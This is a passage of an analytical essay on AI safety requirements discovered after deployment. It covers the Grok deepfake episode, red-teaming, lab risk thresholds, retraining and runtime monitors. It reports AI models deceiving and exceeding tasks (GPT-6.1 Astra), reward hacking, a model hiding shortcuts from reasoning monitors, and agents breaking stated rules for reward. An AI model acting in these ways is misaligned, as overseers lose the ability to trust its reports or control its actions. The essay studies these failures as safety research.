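They describe the episode as misuse by "adversarial users" who deliberately bypassed the safeguards. Virginia, which sued in November 2026 on the same day as Oregon, calls weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature". *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports Virginia's allegation that xAI removed protections standard elsewhere in the industry and instructed Grok to "assume good intent". No court has ruled on this yet, and both lawsuits rely heavily on news reports, so they add little independent evidence.

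Some users did work around filters, but that can't easily explain all of the images. AI Forensics, another nonprofit, analysed more than 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January and found people in minimal clothing in over half of them. That doesn't establish that each person had refused consent, but the share is too large to blame on a few determined attackers. Many users didn't need to look for a way around the safeguards, because xAI had not blocked the obvious requests.

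#### What xAI and others had foreseen

xAI had anticipated that people might use Grok to make sexualised deepfakes. Its terms of use banned sexualising children and "depicting likeness of persons in a pornographic manner", and its privacy assessment mentioned sexual exploitation and blackmail. xAI rated the occasional sexualised deepfake as a "low" risk, partly because it could ban the account responsible. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that xAI had not considered that large numbers of people might make them at once. xAI also had not assessed Grok's account on X separately, because it reasoned that the account processed no new kind of data. But the account replies in public, so anyone reading the thread could see the images it made of people.

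X's risk assessments had a similar gap. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of the platform's three annual risk reports under the Act assessed Grok. One of the reports classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

Outsiders had come close to predicting the episode. On 14 August 2025, fifteen groups signed the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025). Grok's new "Spicy" mode could already make nude videos, but not from photographs that users uploaded. The groups warned that xAI could remove this limit at any moment, which "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". The deepfakes came from image editing rather than from that video mode, but the groups were right about the harm and about how small a product change could cause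 it. Siddiqui and colleagues report that safety teams inside X had also repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let people make sexual images of children or celebrities.

The letter and the privacy assessment are the kind of dated evidence that the test of anticipation calls for, so hindsight bias can't account for them. The goal of making such images wasn't new either, as Euronews (2026) traces the popularity of "nudification" apps to 2017. xAI widened access to the practice and the reach of the results by letting anyone with an X account make such an image and publish it in one step. The missing safeguards were avoidably late, since the need for them was largely known before release.

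#### The response

xAI first blocked such requests to Grok's account on X on 8 January, eleven days after the companies learned of the problem, and extended the block to its other versions on 14 January. In AI Forensics' samples, the share of images with people in minimal clothing had fallen to nearly 10% by then. X said in March that violations had dropped by about half, but the Canadian office objected that nobody outside could tell half of what. In June the office still considered the matter unresolved. The companies refused to suspend the image tool, though they agreed to annual outside audits and to a formal process for anticipating privacy problems.

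A new legal requirement followed in Europe and took effect on 2 December 2026. According to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*, providers may not sell a system that can make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless it has adequate technical safeguards. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed this requirement, because X already had a duty to assess and reduce such risks. British and European regulators are investigating X under rules that predate the scandal. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October, with no finding on whether X had broken those rules.

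### Could red-teaming have found these cases?

Testing before release would almost certainly have exposed the problem with Grok. If it complied with 90% of requests to undress someone, a tester who made two such requests would have had a 99% chance of seeing it comply at least once. The 90% is one person's estimate, but even at 10%, fifty requests would have exposed the problem more than 99% of the time. The Canadian office likewise concluded that the companies could have prevented much of the harm "with forethought and anticipation".

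The opposing claim is that no red team can match the number of people who attack a popular product. Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users for Grok in late 2025. If one in a thousand spent an hour a month trying to break its safeguards, they would spend 83,500 hours in total, while fifty testers working for a week would spend 2,000. If a weakness took an average of 20,000 hours of searching to find, the testers would have about a 10% chance of finding it, and the public would have about a 98% chance within the month. Only one user has to succeed if the rest can copy the method, and Virginia alleges that Grok's users openly traded their methods.

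This arithmetic assumes that professional testers search no better than curious amateurs, but professionals know the system from inside and can practise on it without losing their accounts. If each hour of their work is as productive as ten of an amateur's, their chance of finding the weakness rises to 63%. Having fewer testers than users is therefore a good excuse for missing an obscure weakness, but a poor one for missing something that a competent tester would try early on.

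Attackers' motives are harder to reproduce. Testers can't have an agent extort a real hospital to see whether it complies, and few would be as patient as a spy who wants one particular ministry's email. They can run an agent on a simulated company network to see whether it can carry out such an attack. If it can, that is enough reason to set up monitoring for such attacks before release, even though the test can't show who will attempt one or when.

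The claim about attackers' numbers and motives is therefore strongest in the espionage case, where a capable group got past existing safeguards. Even there, only the attackers' route could not have been known in advance. The requirement "Nobody breaks into a company's computers with Claude's help" was specific enough to test before anyone tried. Attackers who respond to a system's defences may thus create fewer requirements that can be known only after deployment than their ability to adapt suggests. Mostly they force the developer to keep rewriting the specification, which it can do only while it controls the model, not after people have downloaded their own copies.

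## Thresholds, laws and norms revised after release

A released system can become unacceptable even if its behaviour stays the same and nobody discovers a new hazard or form of misuse, because whether it counts as safe also depends on how much risk people accept and how they measure it. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) gives the dominant definition in industry, that a system is safe if it is free from unacceptable risk of harm. The paper adds that there is no universal standard of "acceptable". Each industry decides for itself, partly by value judgement.

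### The acceptance rule

To apply this definition, a developer needs an estimate of the risk, r̂, and a limit, L. It may release the system, or keep it in service, if

$$\hat r \le L$$

If the limit is three serious harms per million conversations and a grader finds two in a sample of a million, the chatbot passes. It would fail next month if a fresh sample contained four, or if the developer or a legislature lowered the limit to one. It would also fail if a better grader rechecked the original sample and found five, even though neither the chatbot's behavior nor its users' behavior had changed.

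The developer also has to decide which estimate to use. If two harms occur in a million conversations, the system passes on the best estimate, two per million, but fails on the 95% upper bound, about six per million.

### The effect of scale

A limit on the total number of harms gets harder to meet as a product becomes popular. If each conversation causes a serious harm with probability p and people hold N conversations a month, the expected number of harms a month is pN. At one harm per million conversations, that means

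$$10^{-6} \times 10^{7} = 10 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 10^{-6} \times 10^{9} = 1000$$

At a rate of one harm per million conversations, a service with 10 million conversations a month causes 10 harms, and one with a billion causes 1,000. To hold the number at 10, the larger service needs a rate of one per 100 million. The requirement is still at most 10 harms a month, but the specified rate is a hundred times stricter because an assumption about the number of users no longer holds. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 100 million takes about 300 million test conversations with no harms, instead of 3 million.

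For harms that fall on one user at a time, there is a decent argument for a limit per conversation, because each user's own risk is the same however many other people use the chatbot, and the benefits grow with use as well. The argument doesn't work for a harm such as an engineered epidemic, where a single case could affect everyone.

Growth is also the easiest of these changes to prepare for. A developer can write the limit as p ≤ 10/N before release and recalculate it every month. A developer that only notices at a billion conversations that the old rate is too high could have tightened the requirement sooner.

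### Capability thresholds

The rule is hard to apply to a catastrophe that has never happened, because there are no cases to count. AI developers use capability thresholds instead. They describe an ability that would make a catastrophe much more likely, and promise certain safeguards if a model has it. Anthropic (2026) calls these promises "if-then" commitments. One of its thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons.

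OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Once a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends the safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

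When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold, so it adopted stricter safeguards called ASL-3, including classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers. In effect, it acted on the highest plausible estimate of the model's capability. Anthropic had described these safeguards in 2023, before the model existed, so the requirement wasn't late. It expected some model to need them but could not have known which one or when.

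By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But these results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial, with ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Whether a threshold has been met can also depend on the unit of measurement. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one way to reach the threshold for automated research is for AI progress to double in speed, meaning two years' progress in one, plausibly because AI is doing the research. If progress normally multiplies the effective computing power behind AI by 9 each year, double speed multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81, not by 2 × 9 = 18. A 30-fold increase in a year would therefore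 fall well short of the threshold, but someone who mistakenly used the 18-fold figure would consider it well past. The difference may soon matter, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, reports that Anthropic warned investors in a share-offering document that it might "imminently" meet its definition of dramatically accelerated progress.

### Revisions that loosened a limit

OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). After the change, it would consider releasing a high-risk model with appropriate safeguards, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. It also removed the risk of mass manipulation from the framework and used its terms of service and monitoring to address that risk instead.

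It is debatable how much the change for high-risk models loosened the limit, because the High level describes what a model can do, not the risk that remains after safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the update strengthens the requirements for minimising risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, calls the new structure more sensible but objects that OpenAI generally did not say how certain it had to be that the safeguards worked. Without that, outsiders can't check whether a model meets the limit. The exception for rivals is a clearer loosening, because a rival's release does not make OpenAI's own model safer, though it may reduce the extra harm that another dangerous model would do.

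Anthropic loosened its acceptance rule in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 split this promise into measures that Anthropic plans to take regardless of its rivals and more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry but no longer commits to following alone. Anthropic also published a roadmap of safety goals, which it will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments.

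The same revision made Anthropic's reporting requirements stricter. Anthropic must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some circumstances, have outside experts review it. It released four more versions of the framework between April and July 2026.

### OpenAI's stricter requirements in 2026

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI raised its estimate of the hacking ability of a forthcoming model, Astra, without changing its Critical threshold for hacking. On 7 August 2026 it determined that Astra might have reached the threshold, and by 1 September, after more tests, it had concluded that Astra had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

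OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The company had introduced monitoring after the break-in, and it extended this to Astra's ordinary internal work with tools. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work, and said that its new security standards had been very costly and had delayed research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023.

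OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September with stronger safeguards, even though the model had reached the Critical threshold. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it had shelved the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that it had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its task without checking back.

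Jain's phrase leaves open whether the model was worse than its predecessor or OpenAI's standard had risen. There is some evidence for both. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected the model to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, in Japan Today) adds that the model had become more persistent, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. But OpenAI had said in August that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

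If a safety requirement has become stricter, a developer also has to decide whether models already in service must meet it. The new requirement is known before the new model's general release, but it was set after the older models were deployed.

### Limits set by law

Legislators can also change the limit, often after a product becomes popular. Millions of people were using companion chatbots, which act as friends or partners, before New York and California passed laws about them. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. Companies must also tell every user that the companion is not human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues.

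California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. As signed, though, it requires the three-hourly reminder only for users the company knows are minors, and the reminder must suggest a break. The company must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for these minors or encouraging them to engage in sexual conduct.

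Some of these duties were easier to foresee than others. Anyone selling a companion chatbot could have predicted that some users would confide suicidal thoughts to it. A competent team would have planned for that before release, so the safety requirement was avoidably late, even though the legal duty was new. The exact rule on three-hour reminders was strictly late, because nothing about chatbots implies three hours rather than two or four, and the two states did not even agree on who should get the reminder.

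A developer that guessed some legislature would want reminders could still have prepared by building an adjustable timer and setting it once the law was final. Researchers have tried something similar with learned policies, training them for a range of limits so that a developer can choose a limit later.

The laws on catastrophic risk were easier to predict, because they partly followed what developers were already doing. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the EU have begun to require frameworks for managing such risks, after several companies had adopted them voluntarily. But the legal limits need not match a company's own. OpenAI has a separate document for complying with these laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, partly because OpenAI may define catastrophic risk differently from these laws and does not tie its own framework to how much computing power was used in training.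 A model could therefore be acceptable under one document but not the other.

*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies in November 2026. An updated federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would add a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself.

### The widening meaning of "safety"

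A limit can also become stricter because people start to count more kinds of harm. Suppose a chatbot causes two physical injuries and ten episodes of serious anxiety per million conversations, and the limit is three harms per million. It meets the limit if only physical injuries count, but exceeds it, with twelve harms, if serious anxiety counts too.

Fearnley and Habli argue that the meaning of "safety" has widened for AI. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual expansion of ideas such as bullying and trauma. Traditional safety engineering dealt mainly with harm to health, property and the environment. It covered severe psychological injury but not ordinary distress. Discussions of AI safety now also cover milder effects on mental wellbeing and other kinds of harm, such as discrimination, damage to democracy and human extinction.

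The meaning of "safety" has expanded partly because of the technology. A chatbot can adapt to one person's weaknesses and talk to millions of people at once, so it can do kinds of harm that older machines could not. But some of the expansion comes from a change in what people care about. Fearnley and Habli, who don't judge whether the expansion is progress, think it encourages developers to consider more of a system's effects and to specify which harms they mean, but has also caused disputes within the field. After an international AI safety summit in 2023, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

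A law's meaning can change even if its wording stays the same. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems that cause physical or psychological harm, but it does not explicitly define psychological harm. Fearnley and Habli cite scholars who want a broad reading that includes general mental health. If a court adopted that reading, a system that was lawful under a narrower one could become unlawful without new legislation.

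Haslam's theory predicts that ideas about harm tend to broaden, so a developer can reasonably expect to be held responsible for more kinds of harm over time. The theory does not predict which kinds will come next, and a particular company may instead narrow the range of harms it covers, as OpenAI did when it removed manipulation from its framework.

### Revising a limit for convenience

A developer that raises its limit whenever a model exceeds it will approve every model while appearing to follow a rule. Suspicion is therefore reasonable when a company loosens its own framework, particularly if it is competing to release the next model and cites its rivals' behaviour as a reason.

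But never revising a limit would be worse. When Anthropic wrote its first framework in 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. They now write and run code, use computers and work through long tasks alone. Anthropic left its highest safety levels largely undefined because it expected to learn more before it needed them. A ban on revisions would also have prevented OpenAI from tightening its rules in 2026, a change that hurt the company considerably.

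The reasons for a revision matter. Anthropic gave three for its February 2026 revision: the thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate was against regulation, and a company could hardly meet the highest requirements alone. To support the third, it quoted a report by RAND, an American research institute, that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Only the ambiguity concerns evidence about how dangerous the models are, and it is at least as good a reason for caution as for the revision. Anthropic had itself treated ambiguity as a reason for caution with Claude Opus 4.

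Anthropic's argument about competition is better. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Evidence could support this claim about total risk. But Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it loosened its promise based on a forecast.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI concluded that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. It also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The point about honesty is a good reason to announce that a promise no longer holds, but it is not evidence that the extra risk is acceptable.

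Developers usually know that a limit will change, but seldom when or to what. They can still state in advance what evidence would make them raise or lower it. After a change, they can publish how their current models perform under both the old and new limits. Anthropic does part of this, since its risk reports must address the gaps between its own measures and those it recommends for the whole industry.

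## Retraining the model

A developer that has adopted a new requirement still has to make the running system meet it. One way is to retrain the model, which changes its weights and therefore its learned policy. Others are to add a runtime monitor, edit the constitution, or reuse learned policies that already exist. Five yardsticks help to compare them:

- Time to take effect: how long people stay exposed after somebody has stated the requirement.
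- Reach: which users, situations and copies of the system the change covers.
- Regressions: what good behaviour the system loses through a change meant to fix something else.
- Strength of guarantee: how sure the developer can be that the system now meets the requirement.
- Reversibility: how easily the developer can undo the change if it turns out to be a mistake.

### From a reported failure to new weights

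The developer first collects cases of the failure from user reports, stored conversations and prompts written to provoke it. It then writes down what the model should have done. For its October 2025 update on sensitive conversations, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe such conversations and good and bad ways to respond. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal responses and rating the models' answers.

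In fine-tuning, the developer gives the model prompts paired with good answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Fine-tuning requires somebody to write good answers, while reinforcement learning requires only a grader that can recognise them. However, in reinforcement learning the model may find answers that score well without meeting the requirement.

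Before rolling out the new weights, the developer tests them on fresh cases of the failure and checks for regressions in everything else. OpenAI checked for regressions when it later gave ChatGPT "safety summaries" to help it recognise risks that become clear only over time. In its internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday responses with and without the summaries.

### Why the change is broad

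A regression can appear far from the original failure because every response depends on the same weights. One step of training moves the weights θ a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss L, the model's error on the new examples:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here η sets the size of the step. If g measures some other behaviour, such as the chance of a helpful answer to a novelist, the same step changes it by about

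$$g(\theta') - g(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\nabla g(\theta)\cdot\nabla L(\theta)$$

To this approximation, the other behaviour stays the same only if the product of the two gradients is zero.

Suppose a model's tendency to contradict a user is the sum of two weights, one that applies when the message describes a hidden force and one that applies when the writer is frightened. Both apply to a frightened man who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, but only the first applies to a novelist drafting a ghost story. Training that raises each weight by 1 raises the tendency by 2 for the frightened man, as intended, but also by 1 for the novelist, who did not want to be corrected.

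Evidence on how far such effects spread is mixed. In a 2025 Anthropic study, summarised by Golechha, Black and Bloom in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated ones. But *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, did not become egregiously misaligned after training on a large set of coding tasks with loopholes. A developer therefore can't assume that a change will be limited to the intended behaviour, or that it will spread to others.

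Retraining is useful because its effects spread to new conversations. A developer trains a model on a thousand conversations about delusions so that it will respond better in the next one.

### Policy repair

Engineers retraining a controller that steers a car or a robot can try to keep the change to it small. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) starts with a learned controller and a separate safety controller, which uses a model of the physics to predict several steps ahead. If the learned controller's proposed action would leave no safe way to continue, the safety controller substitutes another.

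These substitutions can serve as training data. In the simplest repair, engineers run the two controllers together, train the learned one to copy what the pair did, and repeat until the safety controller no longer intervenes. The drawback is that a safe action may be a poor one for the task. Zhou and colleagues proved a limit on the extra cost of the interventions over a run of H steps, if each step costs between 0 and 1 and the original controller was the best possible for its task:

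$$\text{extra cost} \le \epsilon_1 H + \epsilon_2 (H-1) + \epsilon_3\,\frac{(H-1)H}{2}$$

The ε terms are the probabilities of at least one, two and three interventions in a run. The last term grows with the square of H, so repeated interventions could greatly increase the cost. But the bound is loose. In a run of 100 steps, the extra cost can't exceed about 100 anyway, so the bound is informative only if fewer than about 2% of runs need three or more interventions.

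Zhou and colleagues' better repair looks for safe behaviour as close as possible to what the original controller would have done. In effect it solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \pi_\theta(x) - \pi_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(x_t) \le 0 \ \text{ at every step } t$$

where π with the old weights θ₀ is the original controller, π with weights θ is the repaired one, and φ is a formula that is positive in unsafe states.

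They tested this on a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley. After training the controller, they added a speed limit at the top, which the controller broke. The original controller took 83.8 steps on average. The simple repair met the limit but took 89.3 steps, 5.5 more than the original. The minimal repair also met the limit and took 84.9 steps, 1.1 more than the original.

In a second simulation, a car hit an unexpected patch of ice on a roundabout and slid out of its lane. With either repair, it returned to its lane within the required five seconds. When Zhou and colleagues removed the ice, the car with the minimal repair stayed in its lane, but the car with the simple repair cut across the inner edge, possibly because it had learned to steer inwards at that spot. They found this regression only because they tested the car again in the original conditions.

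The driving test also shows why engineers might not want to rely on the safety controller permanently. The controller took 0.39 seconds to compute an action, while the car needed a new one every 0.03 seconds. That delay would be a problem on a real road, where the car keeps moving during the computation, unlike in a simulation that can be paused.

Policy repair requires access to the weights, a formula for what counts as unsafe, and a physics model accurate enough to predict danger, but not the original training data. The process stops when the safety controller has stayed idle for a batch of runs, so the evidence that a repair worked is statistical. A batch was 20 runs in the valley test, and one such batch is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

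### Keeping old guarantees with SafeAdapt

Policy repair trains for the new requirement without certifying that the controller still meets the old ones. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, start from the old requirement instead. Their method lets engineers retrain a controller for a new task with a proof that it remains safe on the old task. It has three steps:

1. List every state of the old task in which some action is unsafe, together with the safe actions there.
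2. Find as large a box as possible around the current weights, so that any weights inside it lead to a safe action in every listed state.
3. Train on the new task. After each update, move any weight that has left the box back to its edge.

The second step passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers, so that it can check infinitely many settings of the weights at once. If a weight can lie between 0.4 and 0.6, each later calculation keeps track of the lowest and highest values that could result. The final ranges tend to be wider than the true ones, so the certified box may be smaller than it needs to be.

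The controller passes the safety test if, in every listed state, it gives the safe actions a total probability of more than M/(M + 1), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any listed state. If every listed state has three safe actions and one unsafe one, the total must exceed 3/4. At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/4 and the unsafe one has less than 1/4, so the controller's most probable action is safe.

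In one experiment, a controller had to cross a small frozen lake without falling into holes, and the holes were in different places in the new task. The table gives averages over ten training runs. Elastic weight consolidation is an older method that penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task.

| Method of retraining | Safe attempts on the old lake | Success on the new lake |
|---|---|---|
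| No restriction | 10% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

On a larger lake, SafeAdapt stayed fully safe on the old task but did slightly worse than the other methods on the new one. The box may contain no weights that do the new task well, and the proof does not rule this out.

The proof also assumes that the states and actions are few enough to list, that every listed state has a safe action, and that the engineers' labels are right. The controller must begin safe with some margin and always take its first choice. If a late requirement makes the current controller unsafe, no certified box exists for that requirement. Engineers could repair the controller first and then use SafeAdapt to protect the repaired version in later updates.

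Neither method is easy to apply to a chatbot, because nobody has a formula that marks a conversation as harmful and there are too many possible states to list. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different 100-word messages.

### What OpenAI's October 2025 update achieved

Developers of language models therefore judge retraining by tests and by how the model behaves in use. OpenAI published three kinds of evidence for its update on sensitive conversations, and the table shows the fall in undesired responses according to each. The first column is calculated from the test scores in earlier sections. For example, if desired responses rose from 27% to 92%, undesired responses fell from 73% to 8%, a relative drop of 89%.

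| Kind of conversation | Automated test | Real use | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

All three measures show that the model improved, but by different amounts. The first two compare the new model with the August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o, which may explain part of the difference. The scoring may explain another part, because OpenAI used its taxonomies both to teach the model and to track its performance. A model that had learned the wording of the taxonomies better than their purpose could still score well. The clinicians' ratings are less open to this problem, although some of the clinicians had also helped to shape the training.

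The self-harm figure from real use also reflects other safeguards, but the update is good evidence that retraining can greatly reduce a known failure within one version of a model.

### Google's accidental penalty

Training can also hide a failure without removing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalized reward hacking, or taking shortcuts. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

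Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related words in the model's reasoning, fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently. If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, it took 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently. Silent shortcuts had quadrupled, but a developer that looked only at what the model wrote would have concluded that the problem had more than halved.

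The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers who retrain a model to meet a late requirement should keep at least one measure of success out of training, because innocent-looking reasoning is no longer good evidence of good behaviour once the model has been trained to produce it.

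### Training for rules that nobody has written yet

Retraining would be less urgent if a model had already learned to follow new rules as soon as somebody stated them. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, tested how far training can produce this. Shen used Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and built tasks in which breaking a stated rule earned more reward than any plan that obeyed it. In one task, the model had to finish a set of computing jobs without exceeding a limit on requests to an outside service.

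One version of the agent earned reward only for its work. Another lost a point if it broke a rule at any time during the task:

$$R_{\text{task}} - \lambda I, \qquad \lambda = 1$$

where I is 1 if the agent broke a rule and 0 if it did not. In theory the penalty works whenever it is larger than the profit from cheating. If the best lawful plan earns 0.7 and the best violation earns 0.9, any λ above 0.2 makes the lawful plan the better choice.

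In the tasks with an allowance, the model broke the rule in 27% of attempts before training, 75% after training for reward alone, and 8% after training with the penalty. When Shen raised the allowance, the penalised agent used the extra requests in 45 of 48 attempts, so it had not simply learned to make few requests.

Shen then gave the agents unfamiliar tasks in which the rules changed partway through. An agent had to release finished work with a valid test report and an approval. After the work passed its test, the owner changed the testing rule, and a later review changed the terms of the approval. The work was still correct, but the agent had to renew both documents before releasing it. In harder versions, the owner also withdrew and later restored permission to use an outside supplier, or the approval added new obligations. The table shows how often the agents finished without breaking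 a rule.

| What changed during the task | Untrained | Trained for reward alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing rule and terms of approval | 67% | 53% | 89% |
| The same, plus permission to use a supplier | 42% | 45% | 56% |
| New obligations brought by the approval | not reported | 27% | 63% |

Shen's main comparison is between 53% for the agent trained on reward alone and 89% for the agent trained with a penalty, but training on reward alone had made the agent worse than the untrained model. Compared with the untrained model, training with the penalty raised the result by 22 percentage points in the first setting and 14 in the second. When several kinds of change occurred at once, the penalised agent still broke a rule or failed to finish in 44% of attempts.

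The agents could read every new rule during the task. They had learned to keep checking what they were allowed to do, but the experiment never required them to recognise a danger that nobody had mentioned. This kind of training can therefore help agents meet a late requirement sooner after it is stated, but somebody still has to discover the requirement. Shen also leaves open whether larger models would show the same pattern.

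The experiment gives a reason to start such training early. Shen took an agent that had already learned to cheat and continued training it, either with or without the penalty. On the tasks with an allowance, the agent broke the rule in 34 of 48 attempts after training with the penalty, compared with 44 of 48 after training without it. The penalty reduced cheating, but the agent still cheated in most attempts.

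### Speed, reach and reversibility

Retraining is slow compared with the overnight edit to GPT-4o's instructions in April 2025. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it noted that it was still working on emotional distress, according to its addendum to the model's system card. It deployed the update on 3 October, seven weeks after the August version it used as a baseline. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% would mean that about 490,000 people showed possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. A developer therefore needs a faster measure to use while it retrains the model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, announced that the company would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models.

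The main advantage of retraining is that it affects every conversation with the model, including those that no filter would recognise as risky. It does not change older models still in service or copies that other people have downloaded.

Retraining changes a model's behavior broadly, which extends a fix to more cases but also causes regressions. A later update can also undo the fix. In one of Shen's experiments, only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded breaking a rule, yet after 128 updates the agent profitably broke the rule in 98% of restricted attempts at one kind of task. A developer that retrains a model to be more capable therefore has to repeat its tests for every requirement it has added since deployment began.

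For language models, the guarantee is limited by the quality of those tests. OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations, so up to one in twenty of those conversations could include a failure. Proofs like SafeAdapt's exist only for small environments in which every possible state is listed.

A developer that has kept the old weights can undo the retraining by restoring them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day, but this also brings back the failure that the retraining fixed. A mistaken change may also persist in newer models after the old weights are restored, because developers often train new models on the answers and reasoning of earlier ones. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* cites evidence that goals and values can pass to a new model through written reasoning, even when developers try to filter some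 of them out.

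## Monitors that check behaviour while the system runs

A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks a model's inputs, outputs or actions while the system runs, and can block them or raise an alarm. A developer can add one instead of changing the model's weights. Unlike safety instructions in the prompt, which work only if the model follows them, a monitor can stop an action the model has already chosen.

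### Proposing, judging and enforcing

Most monitored systems have three parts. A generator proposes an action or an answer, a judge scores it, and an enforcement rule turns the score into a decision. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) gives the example of a hospital assistant that drafts a reply to a patient who feels dizzy after starting a new medicine. The draft is reassuring and doesn't suggest a clinical review. The judge returns a safety score, a measure of how uncertain that score is, and a measure of how little cases of this kind have been audited. If either of the last two is too high, the enforcement rule holds the reply and sends the case for review. Otherwise it sends or blocks the reply depending on the safety score.

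The enforcement rule also has to cover cases where the judge responds too slowly. Malomgré and Simoens would block a high-risk action, such as an irreversible one, but might let a low-risk one through and log it for review.

This separation is useful for requirements discovered after deployment. If the hospital decides that a clinician must approve every reply about medication, it can add that rule to the judge without changing how the assistant drafts replies.

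### Shields

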